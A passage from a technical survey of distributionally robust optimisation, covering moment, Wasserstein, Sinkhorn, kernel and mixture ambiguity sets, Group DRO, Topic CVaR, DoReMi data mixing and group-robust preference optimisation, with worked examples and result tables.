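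If a quadratic a + bᵀz + zᵀCz is at least ℓ(z) for every z, then its expectation under q is an upper bound on E_q[ℓ]. This bound is the same for every q in the set, because it depends only on the mean and covariance. Under mild conditions, the smallest such bound over a, b and C equals the worst-case expected loss. When ℓ is the maximum of finitely many affine functions, the quadratic minus each affine function must be nonnegative everywhere. A quadratic in d variables is nonnegative everywhere exactly when a certain (d + 1) × (d + 1) matrix is positive semidefinite, so the adversary's problem over infinitely many distributions becomes a semidefinite program.

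Suppose demand D has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 30, and a seller stocks 140 units. The loss is the shortage, max(D − 140, 0). The quadratic (D − 90)²/200 is never below this loss, and its average is (30² + 10²)/200 = 5, so the expected shortage is at most 5. It is exactly 5 when demand is 90 with probability 90% and 190 with probability 10%. This distribution has the required mean and standard deviation, and the quadratic equals the loss at both points. With Gaussian demand, the expected shortage would be 1.27.

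Demand that is always either 90 or 190 satisfies the constraints but does not resemble any real market. Kuhn and colleagues give a similar example for Chebyshev's inequality, under which the probability of landing at least k standard deviations from the mean is at most 1/k². A distribution on three points, the mean and one point k standard deviations to each side, reaches this limit. At k = 3, the outer points hold 11.1% of the probability, while a Gaussian has only 0.27% beyond them. Requiring the distribution to have a single peak rules out such cases and lowers the limit to 4.9%. Kuhn and colleagues describe semidefinite programs for some sets that combine moments with a single peak.

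In practice, the mean and covariance are estimates. Delage and Ye allow for errors in both by including every q with

(E_q[z] − μ̂)ᵀ Σ̂⁻¹ (E_q[z] − μ̂) ≤ γ₁ and E_q[(z − μ̂)(z − μ̂)ᵀ] ≼ γ₂Σ̂,

where μ̂ and Σ̂ are the sample mean and covariance, and A ≼ B means that B − A is positive semidefinite. The first condition limits how far the mean can move, and the second limits the spread around the old mean. Suitable values of γ₁ and γ₂ make the set contain the true distribution with any desired confidence.

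However, more data cannot shrink the set to a single distribution. Even with γ₁ = 0 and γ₂ = 1, it contains the mean-covariance set, so the seller's worst case stays at 5 or more after unlimited observations of Gaussian demand. *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Targeted Integral Probability Metrics for General Data Processes* (Fang, Cheng and colleagues, May 2026) calls this lack of convergence a fundamental drawback of moment sets.

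A moment set can also leave the trained model unchanged. For a linear model with squared loss and centred data, the loss is (wᵀz)² with w = (−θ, 1). Its worst-case average over Delage and Ye's set is γ₂wᵀΣ̂w, which is γ₂ times the average training loss, so minimising it gives the ordinary least-squares solution. For neural networks, the loss rarely has the required form, and the matrices are large. For 28 by 28 pixel images, a single matrix has 308,505 separate entries.

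### Moving probability at a cost

Membership in a Wasserstein ball depends on where the new points lie. Let c(z, ẑ) be the cost of moving one unit of probability from an old point ẑ to a new point z. A transport plan π is a joint distribution of ẑ and z with marginals p̂ and q, respectively. The transport cost between p̂ and q is the lowest value of E_π[c(z, ẑ)] over all plans. If c is the distance between the points, this is the type-1 Wasserstein distance. The type-2 distance is the square root of the transport cost when c is the squared distance.

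Suppose group A's inputs all lie at 0 on a line and group B's at 10. Raising B's share from 5% to 50% moves 45% of the probability a distance of 10, which gives a type-1 Wasserstein distance of 4.5. Moving every input by 0.1 gives a distance of only 0.1.

The dual takes one line. For any q whose transport cost from p̂ is at most ρ, any plan π that achieves this cost, and any λ ≥ 0,

E_q[ℓ(z)] = λE_π[c(z, ẑ)] + E_π[ℓ(z) − λc(z, ẑ)] ≤ λρ + (1/n) Σᵢ max over z of {ℓ(z) − λc(z, zᵢ)}.

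Under mild conditions, minimising the right-hand side over λ gives the worst case. For each training point zᵢ, the adversary looks for the new point that maximises the loss minus λ times the transport cost from zᵢ, so a low λ penalises movement only lightly.

Each term in the sum involves only one training example, so at a fixed λ a mini-batch gives an unbiased gradient, provided that the adversary finds the maximum for every example in the batch. The normaliser that caused trouble in the KL problem is absent, and the difficulty is now the search over z.

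### When the search is convex

*Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, 2015) showed when a solver can handle the whole problem at once. Earlier methods relied on non-convex optimisation, which took considerable computation and could miss the worst case.

Their main condition is that ℓ is the maximum of finitely many functions concave in the data. The search then splits into one problem for each function and training point. Each problem maximises a concave function minus a convex penalty, so every local maximum is global, and duality turns the collection into a finite convex program. The hinge loss of a linear classifier, max(0, 1 − yθᵀx), qualifies because it is the maximum of two functions affine in x. For such a loss, the program is linear if the distance is the sum or the maximum of the absolute changes in the coordinates.

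The robust problem can be easier than the ordinary one. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn note that computing an expected loss exactly is intractable in high dimensions, even when the loss is just the positive part of an affine function and the data are distributed uniformly over a cube. The Wasserstein problem avoids this integral because the Wasserstein ball is centred on a finite sample.

### When the ball becomes a regulariser

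Let L be the Lipschitz constant of the loss, the largest rate at which it can change per unit of distance. Moving probability a total distance of ρ can then raise the expected loss by at most ρL, so for a type-1 ball

worst-case loss ≤ mean loss + ρL.

Kuhn and colleagues report that equality holds for logistic regression and many other linear prediction models. For logistic regression, it follows from how fast the loss grows when the adversary can move inputs but not labels. The loss eventually rises at a rate of almost L in its steepest direction. The adversary can therefore gain without limit by moving a point ever further if λ is below L, but no move gives it a net gain if λ is at least L. The best λ is therefore L, and the worst-case expected loss is the mean loss plus ρL.

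For a linear classifier, L is a norm of θ that depends on the choice of distance. With θ = (3, 4) and Euclidean distance, L is 5. If the distance between two inputs is instead the largest change in any feature, L is the sum of the absolute coefficients, 7. At ρ = 0.1 the penalties are 0.5 and 0.7. Both penalties are standard regularisers, so tuning either one in effect chooses a Wasserstein radius.

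The distributions behind this formula can be as implausible as those in a moment set. In the seller's shortage example with a radius of 5, moving 0.55% of the probability from a demand of 90 to a demand of 1,000 uses the whole radius and adds 4.7 to the expected shortage. Moving less probability further brings the increase closer to 5, but the increase never reaches 5. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn construct a worst distribution where one exists, and otherwise a sequence of distributions that approaches the worst case. An upper limit on possible demand would rule out the most extreme moves, but the simple formula might then overstate the worst case.

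The type-∞ distance excludes this behaviour by limiting the largest distance that any probability travels. The worst case over a type-∞ ball is the average, over the training points, of the highest loss within distance ρ of each. This is the objective of adversarial training, which trains a classifier on slightly altered inputs chosen to mislead it. *A General Wasserstein Framework for Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2022) says that the variety of distributions in a type-1 ball has a downside that the literature seldom mentions, and contrasts this with the type-∞ ball. But the type-∞ distance is poorly suited to changes in group shares. Moving even 1% of the probability from group A to group B requires a radius of 10, and the adversary can then move every other input just as far.

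Unlike a KL ball around the sample, a Wasserstein ball can contain the continuous distribution that produced the data. In high dimensions, however, the radius needed to contain it with high confidence shrinks slowly as the sample grows. Fang and colleagues give a radius of order n^(−1/max(2, d)) for n observations in d dimensions, so in ten dimensions, halving the radius takes about 1,000 times as much data. They also review work that obtains the usual 1/√n rate under a weaker requirement, for instance that the ball contain some distribution with the same optimal decision as the true one.

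### Neural networks and small perturbations

A neural network's loss is generally neither concave in the input nor a maximum of a few concave functions, so the search can have many local maxima. To avoid this, Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi proposed in 2018 to fix λ, which replaces the radius with a penalty, and to choose a transport cost that curves upwards strongly enough to cancel the curvature of the loss.

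Let the cost be half the squared distance, and suppose that the gradient of the loss with respect to the input changes by at most M per unit of distance. If λ is greater than M, the function

ℓ(z) − (λ/2)‖z − zᵢ‖²

is strongly concave in z. It has a single peak, and gradient ascent finds it. Training alternates between the two players. For each example in the batch, the adversary takes several ascent steps on the input, and the model then takes a descent step on the altered examples.

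The guarantee covers only small perturbations. Strong concavity implies that the altered input lies within ‖∇ℓ(zᵢ)‖/(λ − M) of the original. If the gradient has length 1 and M is 10, then λ = 20 limits every move to at most 0.1. Larger moves require a λ closer to M, and below M the proof no longer applies. Networks built from rectified linear units, which are common, generally have no finite M because the slope of these units jumps at zero.

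With λ fixed, the radius can still change, as it can with a fixed KL temperature. When training flattens the loss around the examples, the adversary moves them less far and the implied ball shrinks.

With a smaller λ, gradient ascent can still produce useful training examples, but it may stop at a local maximum, so it provides no certificate. A certificate needs an upper bound on each maximum, such as one based on the Lipschitz constant, and these bounds can be very loose for deep networks.

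For a small type-2 radius, the worst case is approximately

mean loss + ρ × √(mean of ‖∇ℓ(zᵢ)‖²).

This is the counterpart of the KL ball's m + √(2κV). The KL penalty depends on how much the loss varies between examples, whereas the Wasserstein penalty depends on how steeply the loss changes around each example. The Wasserstein adversary can therefore affect training even after the model has fitted the data, but it protects against local changes in the inputs rather than against the neglect of groups.

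### Choosing the functions that must agree

An IPM compares two distributions through a class F of test functions:

D_F(q, p) = max over f in F of {E_q[f] − E_p[f]}.

The adversary may choose any distribution q under which the average of every function in F is within ρ of its nominal value. A richer class F restricts the adversary more because these averages reflect more of the differences between distributions. If F is narrow, the adversary can make any change that the averages don't reflect, regardless of its effect on the loss.

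Let s(g) be the smallest number by which F must be scaled up to contain a function g. Inside the ball, the average of g can rise by at most ρs(g). For any g, therefore,

E_q[ℓ] = E_q[g] + E_q[ℓ − g] ≤ E_p[g] + ρs(g) + max over z of {ℓ(z) − g(z)}.

The best g gives the exact worst case under mild conditions, but the last term requires a search over every possible data point. Setting g = ℓ removes the search and leaves

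worst-case loss ≤ mean loss + ρs(ℓ).

This bound no longer involves the adversary, so minimising it is ERM with a penalty on the loss function, where F determines the penalty. Husain's 2020 paper on distributional robustness with IPMs developed the general link to regularisation. The bound can exceed the true worst case because it ignores the requirement that probabilities cannot be negative.

If F contains all functions with values between 0 and 1, D_F is the total variation distance, the share of probability that must move to turn one distribution into the other. The penalty is ρ times the gap between the highest and lowest possible loss. In the earlier three-group example, the losses are 0.2, 1.5 and 4. A radius of 0.1 lets the adversary move 10% of the probability from the majority to the mislabelled examples, which raises the expected loss from 0.52 to 0.90. If the adversary can move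 that 10% to an unseen point with a loss of 10, the expected loss rises to 1.50. If F contains the functions with Lipschitz constant at most 1, D_F is the type-1 Wasserstein distance and the penalty is the one derived above.

In 2019, Staib and Jegelka used a kernel to define F. A kernel measures the similarity of two points, for example by k(z, z′) = exp(−‖z − z′‖²/2), and defines a space of smooth functions built from weighted sums of the functions k(z, ·). F is the set of functions in this space with norm at most 1, and D_F is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). The penalty is the norm of the loss in that space. With a bounded kernel, the distance between sample and population shrinks like 1/√n in any dimension. A neural network's loss may lie outside the space, and its norm is hard to compute even when it doesn't, so practitioners often approximate the penalty.

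Moving probability twice as far doubles the type-1 Wasserstein distance. With the kernel above, moving 5% of the probability from one point to another gives a kernel distance of 0.044 if the points are 1 apart and 0.071 if they are 10 apart, and moving it farther adds almost nothing. The table compares the sets for the two groups at 0 and 10. Its last column shows how far the adversary could move all the inputs together once the set is large enough for B to reach half the data.

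| Set | Size needed to raise B from 5% to 50% | Size needed to move every input by 0.1 | Common move allowed by the first size |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL ball | 0.83 | Impossible | None |
| Delage–Ye moment set | γ₁ = 4.26, γ₂ = 9.53 | γ₁ = 0.002, γ₂ = 1.002 | 4.5 |
| Wasserstein, type 1 | 4.5 | 0.1 | 4.5 |
| Wasserstein, type 2 | 6.7 | 0.1 | 6.7 |
| Wasserstein, type ∞ | 10 | 0.1 | 10 |
| Total variation | 0.45 | 1 | None |
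| MMD with the kernel above | 0.64 | 0.095 | 0.71 |

A Wasserstein ball that covers the change in shares must therefore also cover moves of 4.5 or more, nearly half the distance between the groups. A classifier that must withstand such moves may be unable to separate classes less than 4.5 apart. The total variation and kernel balls allow 45% of the probability to move to any point, although they look milder in the last column. With an unbounded loss, the total variation worst case is infinite.

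These figures depend on how the distance between inputs is measured. In pixel distance, a shifted copy of an image can be farther from the original than an image of another object is. Some methods instead measure distance in the latent space of a generative model.

### Sets defined by the losses themselves

Fang and colleagues replace the generic test functions with the losses of the models under consideration. Their targeted set contains every q with

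E_q[ℓ(θ′, z)] − E_p̂[ℓ(θ′, z)] ≤ ρ for every permitted θ′,

together with a limit on E_q[‖z‖²]. The condition is one-sided, so distributions that lower the losses stay in the set however much they lower them.

The approach is statistically attractive because calibrating the radius requires a bound on the sampling error of each loss, which is a single number, rather than on the distance between two high-dimensional distributions. The radius then shrinks like 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors, in any dimension. Fang and colleagues extend the argument to heavy-tailed losses, dependent observations, missing data and samples with outliers.

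Imposing a condition for every θ′ is intractable, so they draw M parameter settings at random and impose only those M conditions. The sampled set contains the original one, so its worst case is still an upper bound on the original worst case. For losses that are piecewise affine in the data, the sampled problem becomes a conic program. They report better results than existing approaches in an inventory problem with heavy-tailed demand and a regression problem with outliers.

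The construction protects against sampling error and offers little help with a real shift. Applying the condition to the current model, θ′ = θ, gives

worst-case loss ≤ E_p̂[ℓ(θ, z)] + ρ.

If the adversary can reach this limit for every θ, the robust objective is the ERM objective plus a constant, so both select the same model. The full set can select a different model only if its other conditions prevent the adversary from reaching the limit for some θ.

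In the first section's example, the first model's expected loss rose from 0.195 to 1.05 when group B grew from 5% to 50% of the data, while the second model's stayed at 0.25. The targeted set needs a radius of at least 0.855 to contain this shift. At that radius, the limits on the two models' expected losses are 1.05 and 1.105. If an adversary could reach both limits, the first model would have the lower worst-case loss, even though it is the one the shift harms.

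### Smoothing the transport plan

A Wasserstein adversary typically moves each training point to one new point or splits it between a few. Sinkhorn DRO, which Wang, Gao and Xie introduced in 2021, spreads the probability out. It adds ε times a KL divergence to the transport cost. This penalises transport plans that concentrate on a few destinations. The divergence compares the plan with one that draws destinations from a reference distribution ν, independently of the starting point.

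For each training point, the adversary now solves a KL-penalised problem over destinations. The formula from the KL ball applies, with λε as the temperature, and the dual becomes the minimum over λ of

λρ + (λε/n) Σᵢ log E_ν[exp((ℓ(z) − λc(z, zᵢ))/(λε))].

The logarithm of an average of exponentials again replaces the search for a maximum. As ε approaches zero, each term approaches the Wasserstein maximum, provided that ν covers the whole space.

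When the cost is squared distance and the reference measure is flat, the factor exp(−c/ε) amounts to adding Gaussian noise with variance ε/2 to each coordinate of zᵢ. The adversary then gives more weight to the noisy copies with higher losses. If the loss is linear with slope g, the result is a Gaussian centred at zᵢ + g/(2λ), the same point to which the Wasserstein adversary would move zᵢ.

Training therefore needs only samples and their losses, with no concavity assumption. But the average inside the logarithm brings back the bias of the KL problem, now within each example. In the linear case, moving the centre by three standard deviations of the noise makes the relative variance of a single exponential about 8,100, so estimating the average to within 10% would take about 810,000 noisy copies of one example. More noise makes the estimate easier but moves the method further from the Wasserstein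 worst case.

A Sinkhorn ball allows roughly the same shifts as a Wasserstein ball but contains only spread-out distributions. If the reference measure ν is a continuous probability distribution, every Sinkhorn ball lies inside the Wasserstein ball with the same budget, so it is less conservative. The Sinkhorn ball also excludes the training sample itself, and it is empty if the budget is too small.

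### Adding a KL term to the distance

A KL term can also act on the new distribution directly. Shen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *On Over-Conservatism under Low-Probability Extreme Events*, do this in an October 2026 paper on planning wind, solar and storage capacity. Their set contains every q with

(1 − β) × (transport cost from p̂ to q) + β KL(q||p̂) ≤ ρ.

One concern with Wasserstein sets is that they can make rare events much more likely. In one example, electricity demand is 1, 1.5, 2 or 4, with probabilities of 35%, 34%, 30% and 1%. A type-1 radius of 0.15 lets the adversary move 7.5 percentage points of probability from 2 to 4, which makes the extreme event 8.5 times as likely. The transport cost depends on how much probability moves and how far, whereas KL is sensitive to the relative change in a small probability.

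Shen and colleagues report that with β = 0.97 and all other settings unchanged, the probability of the extreme event rises only to 4.79%. Their figures do not support that comparison, because the worst distribution they report has a combined distance of about 0.04 from the original, not 0.15. At a combined radius of 0.15, the adversary could raise the event's probability to about 10%, more than under the Wasserstein ball, so a mixed ball is less conservative only if its radius is small enough.

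The main experiments are fairer because they calibrate both radii to the same 95% level with resampled data. They use ten years of wind, solar and load records and a five-node test network. The table compares the capacity plans.

| Measure | Wasserstein | With KL term |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case probability of the extreme scenario (2.2% in the data) | 15.0% | 7.5% |
| Planned storage (MWh) | 55.47 | 27.72 |
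| Daily cost in normal test scenarios (million yuan) | 0.1598 | 0.1462 |
| Unserved energy in extreme test scenarios (MWh per day) | 166.43 | 165.24 |

On this network, the less conservative plan used half the storage and was almost as reliable in the extreme test scenarios, while costing 8.5% less in the normal ones.

Shen and colleagues prove that the KL term restricts their set to reweightings of the original scenarios, a drawback that the test doesn't show. The transport cost therefore affects only how probability moves among those scenarios, and at every radius their set excludes droughts worse than any in the reference set. The dual combines multipliers for transport with the logarithm of an average of exponentials, which an exponential-cone solver can handle. Solving the problem on a 118-node network took 3,626 seconds, compared with 1,309 for the Wasserstein problem.

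### Using knowledge about the shift

Moment conditions can also describe the test distribution instead of the training distribution. *Robust Generalization despite Distribution Shift via Minimum Discriminating Information* (Sutter, Krause and Kuhn, 2021) gives the example of a heart-disease study in which older men are over-represented. The researchers cannot sample the general population, but they know that its average age is between 40 and 45.

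The method first finds the distribution that satisfies this condition and has the smallest KL divergence from the training data. The solution is again an exponential tilt, but the weights depend on age instead of loss. Suppose 20% of the study's patients are aged 30, 30% are aged 50 and 50% are aged 70, so the average age is 56. The closest distribution with an average age of 45 has shares of about 47%, 31% and 22%. A high loss does not affect these weights, so the method gives mislabelled patients more weight only if they are young.

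In a second step, an adversary chooses the worst distribution that satisfies the age condition and lies within a reverse-KL ball around the tilted sample. The probability that the model's true loss exceeds the computed worst case falls roughly like exp(−rn), where r is the ball's radius and n is the sample size. This guarantee applies to the tilted version of the true training distribution. It may not hold for the general population if that population also differs in a way the age condition does not capture, such as diet.

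A modeller can define one ambiguity set from each source of knowledge and confine the adversary to the intersection of these sets. *Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Şen, Selvi and colleagues, 2026) matches each set to a defect in the data: a type-∞ Wasserstein ball for bounded measurement noise, a total variation ball for outliers, and a type-2 Wasserstein ball for samples from a shifted population.

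An intersection of ambiguity sets is never more conservative than any one of the sets, but it is much harder to compute with. Even deciding whether type-2 Wasserstein balls share a distribution is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient general method. Exact formulations include every combination of one point from each source, so three samples of 1,000 points produce a billion combinations.

Şen and colleagues obtain an upper bound by dividing the loss among the sets. If functions g₁, …, g_K add up to at least ℓ at every point, then for any q in all K sets

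E_q[ℓ] ≤ Σₖ E_q[gₖ] ≤ Σₖ (worst-case average of gₖ over set k).

Each term involves a single set. Restricting the division to affine functions of the data leaves K ordinary worst-case problems with finitely many linear links between them. The bound is exact for quadratic losses over type-2 balls around Gaussians. It also works with gradient-based training of neural networks, though the training reaches only an approximate stationary point. In an experiment training a classifier from noisy moments and histograms, the method roughly halved the excess loss of models trained with a single set.

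## Mixtures of known groups or topics

A mixture set restricts which examples can gain weight together. Someone first divides the training data into m groups with distributions P₁, …, P_m. The set Q then contains every distribution

q = w₁P₁ + … + w_mP_m,

where the weights w_g are non-negative and sum to one. The adversary may choose any group shares, however extreme, but cannot change anything inside a group.

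Let L_g(θ) be the expected loss on group g. The expected loss under q is then w₁L₁(θ) + … + w_mL_m(θ), a weighted average of the group losses. This average is largest when the adversary puts all the weight on the group with the highest loss, so the worst case is the maximum of the L_g(θ). Finding it only requires comparing the m group losses. In the first section's example, the worst case over all mixtures of A and B is 2.00 for the first model and 0.25 for the second.

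A mixture set can contain distributions that are far from the training distribution in KL divergence. In their 2019 paper on group shifts, Sagawa and colleagues pasted photographs of birds onto new backgrounds, with 95% of waterbirds over water and 95% of landbirds over land. Bird type and background define four groups. The smallest, waterbirds on land, has 56 of the 4,795 training examples, so a KL ball would need a radius of 4.45 to contain the distribution consisting only of that group. The mixture set contains that distribution, as well as one in which every bird has the background that is unusual for its type.

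The adversary also cannot single out mislabelled examples. In the earlier example with 5% mislabelled data, if errors are equally common in the majority and the minority, the groups' average losses are 0.39 and 1.625 respectively, so the adversary selects the minority. Only 5% of the weight then falls on wrong labels, compared with 50% under CVaR at α = 0.1. This protection weakens if one group has far more labelling errors than the others, because its loss stays high whatever the model learns.

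### The Group DRO algorithm

Switching all the weight to the current worst group at every step can make training unstable, because batch losses are noisy. The Group DRO algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues changes the weights gradually. In its basic form, each step has four parts:

1. Draw a group g, with equal probability for every group, and then an example from it.
2. Compute the example's loss ℓ and multiply w_g by exp(ηℓ), where η is a step size.
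3. Divide all the weights by their sum.
4. Move θ against the gradient of ℓ, multiplied by w_g and the learning rate.

The second and third parts form an exponentiated-gradient update. If every group loss is known, the new weights maximise the expected loss minus 1/η times their KL divergence from the old weights. This is the exponential tilt from the KL problem, applied to m groups instead of n examples. The normaliser is a sum of m stored numbers, so computing it doesn't require a pass over the training set.

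The table shows two updates with η = 1, each using the average loss of all three groups. The losses at the second step are what the model might have after training mainly to reduce group C's loss.

| | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial weight | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Loss at step 1 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Multiplier exp(loss) | 1.22 | 2.72 | 7.39 |
| Weight after step 1 | 10.8% | 24.0% | 65.2% |
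| Loss at step 2 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Multiplier exp(loss) | 1.49 | 3.32 | 3.00 |
| Weight after step 2 | 5.5% | 27.3% | 67.2% |

At step 2, group B has the highest loss, but C keeps most of the weight because the weights depend on the sum of all past losses. If the losses stayed at their step 2 values, B's weight would need nine more updates to catch up with C's. A smaller η makes the weights less sensitive to noise but slower to react.

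For any given model, the worst case is a single group, but the weights often settle on a mixture because improving one group's loss eventually leaves another group with the worst. For convex losses, Sagawa and colleagues prove that ordinary training with suitable fixed weights gives the same model as robust training, although finding those weights requires solving the robust problem. For non-convex losses, such weights may not exist. In their counterexample with two data points, the robust solution has a worst-case loss of 0.6, while minimising any fixed weighted average gives a worst-case loss of 1.0.

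For convex losses, the error bound after T steps is proportional to m/√T, apart from a logarithmic factor, where m is the number of groups. Doubling the number of groups therefore requires about four times as many steps to guarantee the same error. Each step takes little computation, and the running time was within 5% of that of ordinary training.

The next table gives test accuracies on the birds, on photographs of celebrities and on pairs of sentences. For the celebrities, the model predicts hair colour, and each group is a combination of hair colour and gender. For the sentences, each group combines the logical relation between the two sentences with whether a negation word is present.

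| Dataset | Average, ERM | Average, Group DRO | Worst group, ERM | Worst group, Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 97.0% | 93.5% | 63.7% | 91.4% |
| Celebrities | 94.9% | 92.9% | 47.8% | 88.9% |
| Sentence pairs | 82.8% | 81.4% | 66.4% | 77.7% |

These results required regularisation (see the section on reweighting) and validation data with group labels for choosing settings. In the bird dataset, the validation set was also more balanced than the training set, which made choosing settings easier than it would usually be.

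Small groups are also more prone to overfitting. Sagawa and colleagues therefore add C/√n_g to each group's training loss, where n_g is the group's size and C is a constant chosen on validation data. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 for a group of 56 examples and 0.04 for one of 3,000. On the bird dataset, with a strong penalty on the size of the parameters, the adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

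### Limiting the group weights

The full mixture set includes test populations drawn entirely from one group, even a group with only 0.1% of the data. Hu and colleagues restrict the group weights to an f-divergence ball around the groups' shares of the training data. For KL, the solution is again an exponential tilt, but it uses each group's average loss instead of individual losses. A binary search finds the temperature.

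The groups are called latent categories, but the method does not infer them, so the user must assign every training example to one. Class labels can define the groups, so protection against changed class proportions needs no extra labelling. Records of when or where the data were collected can also define them.

When the adversary can only reweight groups, worst-case error is no longer equivalent to ordinary error. In the earlier comparison, one classifier made all its errors in a single small group and the other had a 6% error rate in every group. With a chi-squared ball of radius 0.25 around the group shares, the worst-case error is 15.6% for the first and 6% for the second, so minimising worst-case error now selects the second.

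Hu and colleagues ran the KL version of this method in the same twelve tests in which KL-robust training without groups did poorly. The table shows six of those tests. The subcategories are the datasets' original classes, before they were merged for the test.

| Dataset and groups | Ordinary error, ERM | Ordinary error, robust | Worst-case error, ERM | Worst-case error, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
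| Census income, classes | 15.3% | 18.7% | 30.4% | 19.1% |
| Phishing sites, classes | 6.1% | 6.0% | 7.6% | 6.5% |
| Satellite images, classes | 25.2% | 32.2% | 39.5% | 39.6% |
| Letters, classes | 14.3% | 19.3% | 36.6% | 22.5% |
| Letters, subcategories | 17.5% | 34.2% | 52.1% | 43.0% |
| Handwritten digits, subcategories | 13.3% | 17.3% | 22.6% | 19.9% |

Worst-case error fell in eleven of the twelve comparisons, and ordinary error rose in eleven. On the letters with subcategories, ordinary error almost doubled. The test used the same groups and radius as training, so the results don't measure performance under a shift that the user did not anticipate.

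### Topics instead of labels

A topic model can supply groups when the data has no group labels. *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling* (Oren, Sagawa and colleagues, 2019) used one to train language models on a mixture of restaurant reviews and news. The paper reports perplexity, the exponential of the average log loss per word, so lower is better. A model trained only on reviews had a perplexity of 32 on new reviews. Adding nine times as many news sentences to the same training reviews raised the perplexity to 43.

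Topic CVaR first sorts the sentences into ten topics with latent Dirichlet allocation, which finds groups of words that tend to occur together. The adversary may raise any topic's share to at most 1/α times its training share. Suppose three topics make up 20%, 70% and 10% of the data, with losses of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.6, and α is 0.2. The adversary raises the third topic, which has the highest loss, to its limit of 50%. It gives the other 50% to the first topic and nothing to the second. The gradient of a sentence from the third topic now counts five times as much as in ordinary training.

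With raw log loss, this adversary would favour topics that are hard to predict even for a perfect model. Suppose the loss is 4.5 on news and 4.0 on reviews, and the best possible losses are 4.4 and 3.5. The model can improve more on reviews, but the adversary would choose news. Oren and colleagues therefore subtract an estimate of the best possible loss for each topic, which they get from a simple model that predicts each word from the previous one. The estimates can all be off by the same amount, because that would not change the order of the topics.

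Topic CVaR was unstable at small values of α, so Oren and colleagues kept α at 0.2 or above, gave every topic at least a tenth of its ordinary weight, and smoothed the losses over time. With 10% reviews in the training data, the method reduced perplexity on reviews by 5.5 points compared with ordinary training, and came close to a version given labels for which sentences were reviews. It also reduced perplexity by about 4 points on hotel reviews, which are similar to restaurant reviews but were not in the training mixture and are not covered by the guarantee.

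The same approach failed without topics. When the adversary could select individual sentences, perplexity exceeded 80 because the worst case could consist entirely of garbled text.

### A subgroup that nobody recorded

Fixing the distribution inside each group prevents the adversary from concentrating weight on isolated errors, but also from concentrating it on any subgroup that the labels do not separate. Suppose the data consist of two equally large groups, G and H, and an unrecorded attribute splits G into a common part with 90% of its examples and a rare part with 10%. Even if the adversary puts all the weight on G, the rare part's share of the total weight rises only from 5% to 10%.

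| | Common part of G | Rare part of G | All of G | H | Worst case over mixtures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.10 | 3.00 | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Model 2 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.395 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Group DRO ranks the two models equally. But if the test data come only from the rare part of G, the first model's expected loss is 3.00, six times the worst case that group DRO computes for it. No choice of group weights can produce a loss that high, because the rare part never makes up more than 10% of any mixture. The rare part is 5% of all the training data, so a KL ball of radius 3.00 or CVaR at α = 0.05 would include this test distribution, but those sets would also let the adversary put extra weight on mislabelled examples.

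Related attributes can partly replace a missing one. Sagawa and colleagues repeated the celebrity experiment without gender, using lipstick and four irrelevant attributes to define 64 groups. Accuracy on the worst of the four original groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when gender was available and 37.8% for ERM. This substitution would not work for a missing attribute that is unrelated to anything in the records.

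### Choosing the pretraining mixture

Developers who train language models on text from many sources, such as websites, books and code, must decide how much of each to include. *DoReMi* (Xie, Pham and colleagues, 2023), the best-known use of Group DRO for this purpose, used the adversary's weights to set these proportions and discarded the robust model.

The method first trains a small reference model in the ordinary way. It then trains a second model of the same size with Group DRO, treating each source as a group. The loss on each token is the second model's loss minus the reference model's, with negative values set to zero. This excess loss has the same role as the adjusted loss in Topic CVaR. After every batch, the method multiplies each source's weight by the exponential of its average excess loss, renormalises the weights, and mixes them with the uniform distribution, which gets a 0.1%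 share. The weights averaged over the whole run set each source's share of the training data for a larger model.

Xie and colleagues used models with 280 million parameters to choose the training mixture for a model with 8 billion on The Pile, a public collection of 22 text sources. Training the small models took 8% as much computation as training the large one. General web text rose from 11% to 61% of the mixture, while scientific papers from ArXiv fell from 10.5% to 0.4%. The large model's average accuracy on five language tasks was 6.5 percentage points higher than with the default mixture, and the model reached the default's final accuracy in 2.6 times fewer steps. Perplexity was also lower on all 22 sources, including those whose share of the mixture shrank.

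This is evidence of better training, but it does not show that the worst-case problem was solved. The large model minimises its average loss under a fixed mixture, which need not give the robust solution when the loss is non-convex. The weights also depended on the proxy, and a different web collection gained the most weight when the proxy had 1 billion parameters. The large model's highest log-perplexity on any source was 1.58 with those weights, 1.46 with the smaller proxy's weights and 1.71 with the default mixture. The larger proxy was worse than an ordinary model of its size on every source, so Xie and colleagues suspect that the optimiser works less well at that scale.

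Later methods have moved away from the worst case. *Data Mixing Agent* (2025) describes RegMix, a 2024 method that trains many small models on random mixtures and evaluates them on the target benchmarks. *Chameleon* (2025) derives the weights from how a small model represents the data instead of from its training losses. *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026) reports that the weights in DoReMi can oscillate strongly when training uses each text only once. Stabilising them may then require a large part of the corpus, which would make the preparation take too much compute.

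Researchers are also reconsidering how to choose the groups. Xie and colleagues noted that grouping by source allows only coarse control, but that very fine groups would let the adversary concentrate on a few bad examples. *Topic Over Source* (2025) proposes weighting topics instead of sources, as Topic CVaR did.

### Groups with different preferences

Group DRO can also protect groups of people whose preferences differ. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) applies it to direct preference optimisation (DPO) by minimising the highest DPO loss of any group. The algorithm draws groups in proportion to their size and corrects for this by dividing each loss and gradient by the group's share of the data.

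The method also adds the person's group to the prompt, which matters when groups have opposite preferences. Suppose 80% of people prefer response 1 and 20% prefer response 2. Ordinary DPO without group information gives a margin of 1.39 in favour of response 1, with a loss of 0.22 for the majority and 1.61 for the minority. Minimising the worst group's loss gives a margin of zero and a loss of 0.69 for both groups, so the model learns neither preference. This is the label-flip problem from the first section. If the prompt names the group, the model can learn a separate preference for each, and the adversary only has to correct for groups that are small or hard to learn.

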